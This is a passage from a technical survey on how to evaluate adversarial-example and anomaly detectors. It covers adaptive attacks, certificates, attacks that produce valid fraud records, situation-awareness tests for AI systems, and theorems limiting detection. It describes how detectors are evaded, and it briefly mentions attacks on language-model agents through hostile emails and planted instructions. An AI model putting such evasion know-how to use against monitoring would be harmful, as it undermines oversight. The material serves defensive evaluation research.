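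Testing with several attacks helps avoid overrating a defence that happens to stop only one of them. On Swin-T, TriScore's AUROC ranged from 58% to 71% across the ten attacks that weren't designed to evade the detector. It was 70% under AutoAttack and lowest under an older attack by Carlini and Wagner, so a suite of attacks that is effective against classifiers isn't necessarily effective against detectors.

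AutoAttack in its usual form is designed to change the classifier's label and is not tailored to the particular defence. This explains how the multi-resolution defence modelled on eye movements could keep 62% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack but only 11% under an attack designed for it. A poor result against a standard suite is therefore good evidence that a defence is weak, but passing the suite is only a minimum test.

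### Certificates and costs

Attacks can show that a detector fails but can't prove that it is robust, since a better attack may always exist. A certificate proves that no attack within the budget can push a result past some limit. For example, the earlier three-pixel detector has the score 0.3x₁ − 0.2x₂ + 0.1x₃, so with ε = 8 no attack can change its score by more than 4.8. The alarm threshold is 23.5, so any cracked part that scores above 28.3 before an attack will still be caught after any attack within the budget.

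If 40 of 100 cracked parts score that high, the certified detection rate is 40%. For a neural network, the largest possible change is hard to calculate exactly, so a certificate usually relies on a cautious estimate, and the certified rate may be lower than the true worst-case rate. If the best known attack leaves 70% of parts detected, the true worst-case rate is between 40% and 70%. The certificate doesn't cover a budget of 9 levels or an attack that uses a sticker.

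Some guarantees concern false alarms instead. The detector by Zhou and colleagues tests whether a batch of images differs statistically from clean ones. It is guaranteed to flag at most 5% of clean batches, but there is no guarantee for attacked batches. With ten images per batch, one of its two statistics flagged every batch under ordinary PGD but only 18.6% when the attacker targeted it. The combined test, when targeted, still flagged 81.8% of batches of ten and 99.8% of batches of 20.

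An attacker can also hide altered images among clean ones. When only 10 of the 50 images in a batch came from an ordinary PGD attack, the combined test flagged 35% of batches. Batch detection rates aren't comparable to detection rates for single images, and a correct alarm doesn't show which images to reject.

When attacks nearly always succeed eventually, it helps to measure how hard they are to carry out. Two such measures are Carlini and Wagner's 10% increase in distortion and the 14 to 46 queries typically needed to break the defended language-model agents. But there is no general way to convert distortion into a monetary cost. A 10% larger change to a digital image may cost the attacker nothing, while a slightly larger patch on a road sign could get the attacker caught.

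### Attacks that produce valid records

A perturbation budget works tolerably for photographs, because almost any small change to a photograph gives another photograph. A loan application is different. For a loan of L over t months at a monthly interest rate r, the instalment must be

L · r(1 + r)ᵗ / ((1 + r)ᵗ − 1).

A $10,000 loan at 1% a month over 36 months has a monthly instalment of $332.14. If an attack changes the loan to $9,500 but leaves the instalment alone, a simple check will reject the record, because the instalment should be $315.54.

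*FraudBench* (Zeng, Bi and colleagues, 2026) compared three ways to handle such rules on public financial data. The simplest is to ignore them. The second runs the same attack and then discards invalid records. The third makes the attack obey the rules by recalculating the instalment or restoring a valid category after every step, so that a card can't be half Visa and half Mastercard. Zeng and colleagues ran the third kind both with and without a limit on which fields the attacker may change. For example, a borrower can misstate an income but can't edit a credit bureau's records.

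The table shows how many altered records both changed a neural network's decision and satisfied all the rules, averaged over three runs. The attack was a variant of PGD with the same budget throughout.

| Data | Rules ignored, or invalid records discarded afterwards | Rules built into the attack | Rules and limits on access built in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lending Club loans | 3.7 | 2,071.0 | 2,832.3 |
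| IEEE-CIS online payments | 0 | 93.7 | 4.3 |
| Sparkov simulated card payments | 0 | 17.0 | 13.0 |

On the loan data, the model looks almost immune after invalid records are discarded because the attack was bad at producing valid ones. Oddly, limiting the attacker's access raised the number of valid records. The attack changed about 2,830 decisions with or without the limit, but without it, roughly a quarter of those records broke some other rule, such as having more open accounts than accounts in total. Freezing the fields that a borrower can't change probably prevented those errors. On the IEEE-CIS data, the limit removed most of the danger because the model relied heavily on fields outside the attacker's control. On Sparkov, it made much less difference.

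Whether an evaluation counts invalid records can even change which model seems best. Under a black-box attack on the IEEE-CIS data, the neural network ranked first of three models when invalid records counted and last when the evaluator discarded them.

Zeng and colleagues also measured PR-AUC, which summarises the trade-off between the detection rate and the share of alarms that are real. On the loan data, the neural network's PR-AUC was 0.308 without an attack. It fell to 0.105 when the attack ignored the rules, recovered to 0.306 after filtering, and fell back to 0.105 when the attack obeyed the rules and the access limits. Adversarial training raised the last figure to 0.316. The model was weak even without an attack, since guessing would score about 0.20 on data in which 20% of loans default.

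A valid record is not always useful to a criminal. The counts include any change of decision, so they may include good loans that the attack made look risky, which no fraudster would want. A stolen-card payment that avoids an alarm only because the amount has fallen to a few cents also gains the criminal little. Zeng and colleagues call their budget a first-order stress test and recommend that future work measure the attacker's costs and profits. *The Feature Space Illusion* (Simonetto, Cordy and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar gap in research on blockchain fraud detectors, which had not examined their robustness to attackers with economic motives and real-world constraints.

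Evaluators of industrial detectors must also decide in advance which readings the attacker can forge, which physical laws the forged readings must obey, and what harm must still occur. Suppose an attacker wants a water tank to overflow. Its floor area is 10 square metres, and it gains 5 cubic metres of water an hour while losing 1, so the level should rise by 0.4 metres an hour. A forged level reading that stays constant contradicts the flow meters, and an attacker who controls only the level gauge can't change their readings. An unrestricted attack program might evade the detector by changing the flow readings too, or by switching off the real pump, which would produce normal data but prevent the overflow.

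### Freezing the simulation

The measures so far concern alarms and classifications, but a person or system can raise the right alarm and still misunderstand the scene. The usual objective test for human operators is the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT), in which researchers freeze a simulation, blank the displays and ask the operators questions. According to *AI Awareness* (2025), Endsley used it in simulated air battles to ask pilots about their own position, heading, altitude and weapons, and about the enemy.

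*Predicting Situation Awareness from Physiological Signals* (2025) gives a detailed example using control tasks, including pumping fuel between tanks. After each trial, participants answered 18 yes-or-no questions from a bank of 91, with six questions on each of Endsley's three levels. A perception question might be whether a certain pump was on, a comprehension question whether the fuel in a tank was rising or falling, and a projection question whether the tank would drop below its lower limit in the next 30 seconds. Participants earned money for correct answers. Someone guessing every answer would get about nine right, so a score of 50% shows no awareness.

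A common alternative is to ask people to rate themselves. In the Situation Awareness Rating Technique, as *A Study on Human-Swarm Interaction* (2025) explains, the score is

understanding − (demands on attention − supply of attention).

Self-ratings of situation awareness are of little use for measuring robustness to deception, because a successful deception leaves its victim confident. The officers on the *Helge Ingstad* were sure that the lights ahead were stationary and would probably have rated their understanding highly. A SAGAT question about which nearby objects were moving would have exposed the mistake.

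### Asking an AI system the same questions

An equivalent test for an AI system would stop a task at an unpredictable moment, remove the recent images from the system's input and ask about each level of situation awareness. Because the system is software, the experimenter can question a copy and let the original continue undisturbed. Projection needs more than one question. *Visioning Human-Agentic AI Teaming* (2026) suggests assessing how far ahead a system predicts, how many possible futures it considers and how often it revises them.

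*SCOPER* (Wei, Fang and colleagues, 2026) comes close to measuring robustness to deception. It had vision-language models direct a simulated robot through 870 household tasks. During the tasks, the models answered 3,450 questions about such things as the state of an object, whether the last action had worked and what remained to be done. Software scored the answers against the true state of the simulation. Models answered between 39% and 68% correctly, depending on the model and the simulator, compared with about 97% for people. The best model, GPT-6 Astra, completed 42% of the tasks, while people completed 95%.

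Wei and colleagues also gave models some of the information they were missing. Telling a model the true state of every visible object raised its success rate by 2 to 4 percentage points, while telling it whether its last action had worked raised the rate by 7 to 12 points. The larger gain suggests that the models often failed to judge the results of their own actions, though information about the last action was also more directly relevant to the next decision.

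Right answers don't guarantee timely action. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *DriveStreamBench*, gave models instructions such as to raise an alert when the car in front starts moving. Every second, the model received two new video frames and had to raise the alert or stay silent. The score is the harmonic mean of two rates, timely alerts when the event happens and silence when it doesn't. A model that is on time in 90% of eventful clips but silent in only 10% of uneventful ones gets

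2 × 0.9 × 0.1 / (0.9 + 0.1) = 18%,

where an ordinary average would give 50%. Models that were good at recognising objects and their positions did not reliably raise alerts at the right time, and all of them scored far below people. *DriveHierarchy* (2026) likewise tests driving models both on questions about a scene and on acting in it.

Neither the household tasks nor the driving clips involve an adversary. *WGSR-Bench* (2025) comes closer, because it tests language models on wargames with an opponent and incomplete information. But missing information is easier to allow for than false information, since a system may be able to identify what it hasn't observed. *Exploring Consciousness in LLMs* (2025) mentions another language model test, SA-Bench, which covers all three of Endsley's levels.

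The household benchmark's paired design could be used to measure robustness to deception directly. Wei and colleagues took 180 tasks with a planned mishap, such as an object slipping from the robot's grip, and made a copy of each that was identical except that it had no mishap. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 73% of the copies and 60% of the originals. A deception test could replace the mishap with false evidence. On a simulated ship, for example, the experimenter could run the same voyage with true and spoofed GPS, pause both runs at the same moment and ask the system what position the GPS shows, where the ship really is and where it will be in ten minutes. A system that answers only the first question correctly in the spoofed run has read the GPS correctly but been deceived by it.

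### What a credible evaluation must report

- What the attacker knows, what they can change and by how much.
- Performance without an attack, including the false-positive rate on new normal data. Borji's seemingly robust detector, which flagged 77% of unseen normal images, shows why.
- The detection rate at a false-positive rate that operators could tolerate, as well as AUROC.
- For a classifier with a detector, the share of inputs both misread and undetected, counting only those that the classifier got right before the attack.
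- The strongest adaptive attack on the complete system, with the values of λ tried and the number of steps, restarts and queries, plus a standard suite for comparison.
- Evidence that altered inputs are valid and still do what the attacker wants, and what they cost to produce.
- For situation awareness, answers scored against the truth at each level, with and without the deception.
- Whether the error changed what the whole system did, as SABER measures for vehicles.
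- Whether any claim to detect every attack is compatible with the theoretical limits on detection.

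## Is there a limit to what detection can achieve?

Tramèr (2022) proved in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* that letting a classifier reject suspicious inputs helps much less than it seems to. A detector that withstands every change up to size ε can be turned into a classifier that withstands every change up to ε/2 without rejecting anything. Since researchers have found robust classifiers very hard to build, highly robust detectors should be hard to build too. This result applies to the many defences that add a detector to an ordinary classifier because noticing that someone has tampered with a photograph of a ship seems easier than working out which ship it shows.

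### From a detector to a classifier

In this theorem, a detector is a classifier that can also answer "reject". It is robust on an unaltered input x if it labels x correctly and, for every altered version of x within distance ε, either gives the correct label or rejects. A detector that rejects every input is not robust, because it fails to label x.

Tramèr's classifier takes an input x̂, which an attacker may have altered, and follows three steps:

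1. Run the detector on x̂. If it gives a label, return that label.
2. If the detector rejects x̂, search the inputs within ε/2 of x̂ for one that it accepts, and return the label of that input.
3. If there is no such input, guess.

For example, suppose each input is a single number, with an unaltered tanker at 100 and an unaltered ferry at 111. The detector labels inputs from 98 to 102 "tanker" and inputs from 109 to 113 "ferry", and rejects everything else. It is robust on both ships for ε = 8, because no number within 8 of either ship gets the other ship's label.

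The detector rejects the tanker whether an attacker moves it by 4, to 104, or by 7, to 107. In the first case, the classifier searches from 100 to 108, finds only "tanker" and answers correctly. In the second, it searches from 103 to 111, finds only "ferry" and answers incorrectly.

To prove the theorem, suppose the classifier gives the wrong answer for some x̂ within ε/2 of x. This can happen in three ways, and in each case the detector was not robust on x:

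- **The detector gave x̂ the wrong label.** Since x̂ is within ε of x, the detector fails on x.
- **The search found an input x′ with the wrong label.** The triangle inequality says that a detour is never shorter than the direct route, so d(x, x′) ≤ d(x, x̂) + d(x̂, x′) ≤ ε/2 + ε/2 = ε. The detector therefore gives a wrong label within ε of x.
- **The search found nothing, and the guess was wrong.** The search covered x itself, which is within ε/2 of x̂. The detector must therefore have rejected x, an unaltered input.

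A detector that is robust on 80% of inputs therefore yields a classifier that is robust on at least 80%. The classifier is also at least as accurate as the detector on unaltered inputs, because it repeats every label the detector gives.

Nobody could use this classifier in practice, because no known method can reliably search all the images near a photograph for one that a neural network accepts. Tramèr argues that the result is still surprising, because researchers don't know how to make a classifier more robust by giving it more computing time. The evidence suggests that the main obstacle is a shortage of training data, yet the construction needs no extra data. This argument depends on current knowledge, and someone may yet find a way to use extra computation.

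The theorem applies to a detector such as PatchGuard, which classifies parts as normal or defective, if engineers add a third answer for suspected tampering. If no classifier could be robust on more than 80% of the images at 4/255, no version of the detector with the third answer could be robust on more than 80% of them at 8/255. The theorem doesn't limit how well a detector can find cracks in unaltered photographs, because it is about tampering.

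### The converse and its cost

Tramèr also proved the reverse by building a detector from a classifier that withstands changes up to ε/2. The detector runs the classifier on x̂ and searches within ε/2 of x̂ for any input that gets a different label. If it finds one, it rejects x̂. Otherwise it returns the classifier's label.

Suppose this detector gives a wrong label to some x̂ within ε of x. Then the classifier gives that same wrong label to everything within ε/2 of x̂, including the point halfway between x̂ and x. That point is also within ε/2 of x, so the classifier was not robust on x. The proof requires such a halfway point, which exists for pixel values on a continuous scale but not for two sentences that differ by one word.

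The new detector also rejects unaltered inputs that lie close to a boundary between classes, so its accuracy on unaltered inputs falls to the classifier's accuracy under attack. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reviewed 186 robust classifiers from RobustBench, a public ranking. The most robust one on CIFAR-10 correctly labels 93.6% of unaltered photographs, and 75.28% under attack at ε = 8/255. The converse would turn it into a detector for changes up to 16/255. That detector would reject at least 18% of unaltered photographs, a far higher false-positive rate than most operators could accept.

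### What 14 detectors implied

The theorem gives a quick way to check a published claim. Tramèr converted the results of 14 detectors into a single figure, the share of inputs on which each was supposedly robust:

robust share ≥ 1 − false-positive rate − share of attacks missed − classifier's ordinary error rate.

One detector for CIFAR-10 had a false-positive rate of 20%, missed 19% of attacks and used a classifier with an error rate of 5%. Subtracting these rates from 100% shows that the detector and classifier together handled at least 56% of images correctly when attacks could change an image by a total length of 4. By the theorem, this implies a classifier that is robust on at least 56% of images at length 2. The best classifier Tramèr knew of was robust on 10% at that length.

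The claims for 12 of the 14 detectors implied a classifier far more robust than the best one known, though none of the papers claimed such a breakthrough. Most had tested only fixed attacks, and some of the others had probably used weak adaptive ones. One test on handwritten digits allowed changes larger than the average distance from a digit to the nearest image of a different digit, so an attacker could have turned one digit into another. The detector's designers still reported that it missed at most 5% of attacks.

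The theorem can show that a claim implies a much bigger one, but not that the claim is false. In many of these cases, though, researchers later broke the detector with stronger attacks.

Classifiers have improved since 2022, but not enough to make the boldest claims plausible. Bunzel's figures cover only certain budgets, but a classifier can't do better against a larger budget than a smaller one, so the figures are an upper limit on how well it can do against larger budgets.

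| Images and budget ε | Claimed for the detector | Implied budget for the classifier | Best classifier in Tramèr's comparison | Ceiling from Bunzel's 2026 review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 20/255 | 81% | 10/255 | 59% | 75.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 26/255 | 80% | 13/255 | 44% | 75.3% |
| CIFAR-10, length 1.7 | 90% | 0.85 | 66% | 87.3% |
| ImageNet, 10/255 | 76% | 5/255 | 30% | 62.1% |

The newest classifier in the ranking dates from 2024. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) reports a slightly higher result on CIFAR-10, 76.63% at 8/255, for a defence that uses randomness. That is still below the 80% and 81% in the table, and stronger attacks may lower it. The multi-resolution defence also used randomness, and its accuracy fell sharply when attackers averaged more gradients.

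The top classifier's accuracy on CIFAR-10 also depends on the attack. It scored 78.21% under 50 steps of PGD in *MeanSparse* (2024), the paper that introduced it, but 75.28% under AutoAttack.

Some of the more modest claims may no longer look remarkable. One detector's claimed 68% on ImageNet at 2/255 implies a classifier with 68% at 1/255. The leading ImageNet classifier scores 62.1% at 4/255 and 78.8% on unaltered images, so it could well reach 68% at 1/255. Even then, the detector would still need testing against an adaptive attack.

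Accuracy under attack may also have a ceiling well below 100%. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, predict that adversarial training on CIFAR-10 will level off at about 90% under the usual limit on how much an attacker may change each picture. In a small test, they estimated that people would level off near 90% too, because some changes within that limit make a picture no longer match its original label. If they are right, a detector that was robust on more than 90% of these pictures at twice the usual limit would imply a classifier better than people.

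Results for certified defences closely match the factor of two. Tramèr cites a classifier with a certified accuracy of 39% at 4/255, which by the converse implies a detector with 39% at 8/255. An efficient detector, designed independently, was certified at 37% at 8/255. When both budgets were doubled, the classifier's figure was 33% and the detector's was 32%.

### The same factor of two in codes and sensors

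Engineers who send data over noisy lines have long known a similar rule. If a transmitter sends each bit three times, so that the only valid messages are 000 and 111, the receiver can detect up to two flipped bits but correct only one. For example, if noise changes 000 to 110, the receiver can detect the error because 110 isn't valid, but correcting it to the nearest valid message gives 111 instead of 000.

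If any two valid messages differ in at least D places, the receiver can detect up to D − 1 errors and correct up to half that number, rounded down. In Tramèr's theorem, unaltered images correspond to valid messages, and searching for a nearby accepted image resembles correcting a received message to the nearest valid one.

The redundancy condition for sensors has the same form. Correcting q false sensors requires any two possible states to produce different readings on more than 2q sensors, while detecting that some sensors are false requires different readings on only more than q.

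| | Smallest difference between valid cases | Detectable | Correctable |
|---|---|---|---|
| A bit sent three times | 3 bits | 2 flipped bits | 1 flipped bit |
| Five gauges that read the same quantity | 5 readings | 4 false readings | 2 false readings |
| Images whose classes differ by at least 21 levels in some pixel | 21 levels | Changes of 20 levels | Changes of 10 levels |

The last row describes an ideal detector that knows every possible unaltered image, which no real detector does.

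The designer of a code can choose messages that are far apart, but the designer of an image classifier can't change the fact that some ferries look like tankers. Control engineers are in between, because they usually can't choose the physical process but can choose how the controller feeds back into it. Fawzi and colleagues show that this choice can make the process more resilient to false sensor readings.

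### Can a detector learn from normal data alone?

Tramèr's theorem starts from a detector that already works to some degree. Fang, Li and colleagues asked in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (2022) when a system can learn to detect anomalies from training data that contain none. They call detection learnable if some training method's error approaches the lowest its type of model allows as the number of normal examples grows. The same method must do this for every combination of normal and anomalous data under consideration, and for any share of anomalies.

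Detection generally isn't learnable when normal and anomalous data overlap. Suppose normal readings are spread evenly from 0 to 10 and anomalies from 8 to 18, so that a fifth of each lies between 8 and 10. Whether it is best to flag readings in that range depends on how common anomalies are.

| Share of anomalies | Total error if the detector accepts 8–10 | Total error if it flags 8–10 |
|---|---|---|
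| 10% | 2% | 18% |
| 90% | 18% | 2% |

The training data are the same in both rows, because they contain only normal readings, so no training method can make the right choice in both. Fang and colleagues express this as a necessary condition. For every share α of anomalies,

lowest total error = (1 − α) × lowest false-positive rate + α × lowest miss rate.

In the example, the right-hand side is zero, because a detector can avoid all false positives by flagging nothing, or all misses by flagging everything. The left-hand side is 2% when α is 10%, so the condition fails.

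Even when normal and anomalous data don't overlap, detection may not be learnable. There are always gaps between the normal examples in the training data, and nothing in the data shows which gaps might contain anomalies. Fang and colleagues proved that standard fully connected neural networks can learn detection for all non-overlapping data only if the number of possible inputs is finite, in which case a large enough network suffices. Digital images meet this condition, but even for a small colour photograph the number of possible images has more than 360,000 digits. We can therefore infer little from the theorem about how well a detector will learn from a few hundred photographs.

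*A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) strengthened the negative result by showing that no training method can guarantee a total error below α(1 − α), where α is the fraction of inputs that are anomalies, if the only assumption is that normal and anomalous data don't overlap. If 10% of inputs are anomalies, the bound is 9%, only slightly below the 10% error of a detector that never raises an alarm.

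More specific assumptions make detection possible. If every anomaly is more than a known distance τ from all normal data, a detector can store normal examples in a memory bank and accept any input within τ of one of them. This detector never misses an anomaly, and its false-positive rate approaches zero as the number of examples grows. If the normal data also lie within a region of known size, engineers can calculate in advance how many examples are enough. Garov and Chaudhuri obtained similar results without a known gap, provided that the density of the normal or the anomalous data changes smoothly.

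Fang and colleagues also studied the case where the normal data come from one of a finite number of distributions. Detection is then learnable if and only if, for each distribution, a single rule comes close to both the lowest false-positive rate and the lowest miss rate, whatever anomalies occur. This compatibility condition requires the possible inputs to lie within a bounded region.

The problem remains when success is measured by AUROC, which doesn't depend on the share of anomalies. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024) proves similar impossibility results for AUROC and concludes that no single method will work everywhere. *GradPCA* (2025) includes a simpler theorem that for any detector there is some distribution of anomalies on which it does no better than guessing. One such distribution is an exact copy of the normal data, which is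 what a careful intruder tries to produce.

These theorems don't rule out good results on particular datasets. Fang and colleagues say that detection may not be learnable when anomalies closely resemble normal data, as with CIFAR-100 and CIFAR-10, yet AROS scored 88% on that pair. A guarantee must cover every anomaly its assumptions allow, while a benchmark contains only a few kinds. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that practical methods may work because real data have helpful properties, such as a gap.

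An attacker can shrink the gap between anomalies and normal data. If all anomalies start more than 10 units from the normal data and an attacker can move them by 4, the guaranteed gap shrinks to 6. The detector then needs a lower threshold, and more normal examples to keep false alarms rare. An attacker who can move anomalies by more than 10 units may be able to close the gap.

### What the theorems leave open

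Tramèr's proof requires a distance that obeys the triangle inequality, and the size of a sticker does not. Suppose an attacker may cover one square of 50 by 50 pixels. One sticker in the top left corner turns x into x̂, and another in the bottom right corner turns x̂ into x′. Each step is within the limit, but a single sticker that turned x directly into x′ would have to cover almost the whole picture. The theorem therefore leaves open whether a detector could be much better at noticing stickers than any classifier is at labeling images correctly despite them. It is also hard to apply to decoys and planted instructions, which have no obvious measure of size.

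The theorem also sets no limit on how much robustness can improve with new information. It compares a detector with a classifier that receives the same input. If both also receive radar readings that the attacker can't change, both may become much more robust. Similarly, information about which text came from the user protects a language-model agent that plans its actions before reading any emails, so the agent doesn't have to recognise a hostile email.

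Finally, these results concern the worst case. An input counts as a failure if any permitted change fools the system, however long an attacker would need to find it. Suppose an attacker needs 20 attempts on a live system and each has an independent 10% chance of raising an alarm. The attacker would complete all 20 unnoticed only 12% of the time, but a worst-case measure does not reflect this protection. However, an attacker who can practise on a copy of the system may need only one live attempt, which would go unnoticed 90% of the time.
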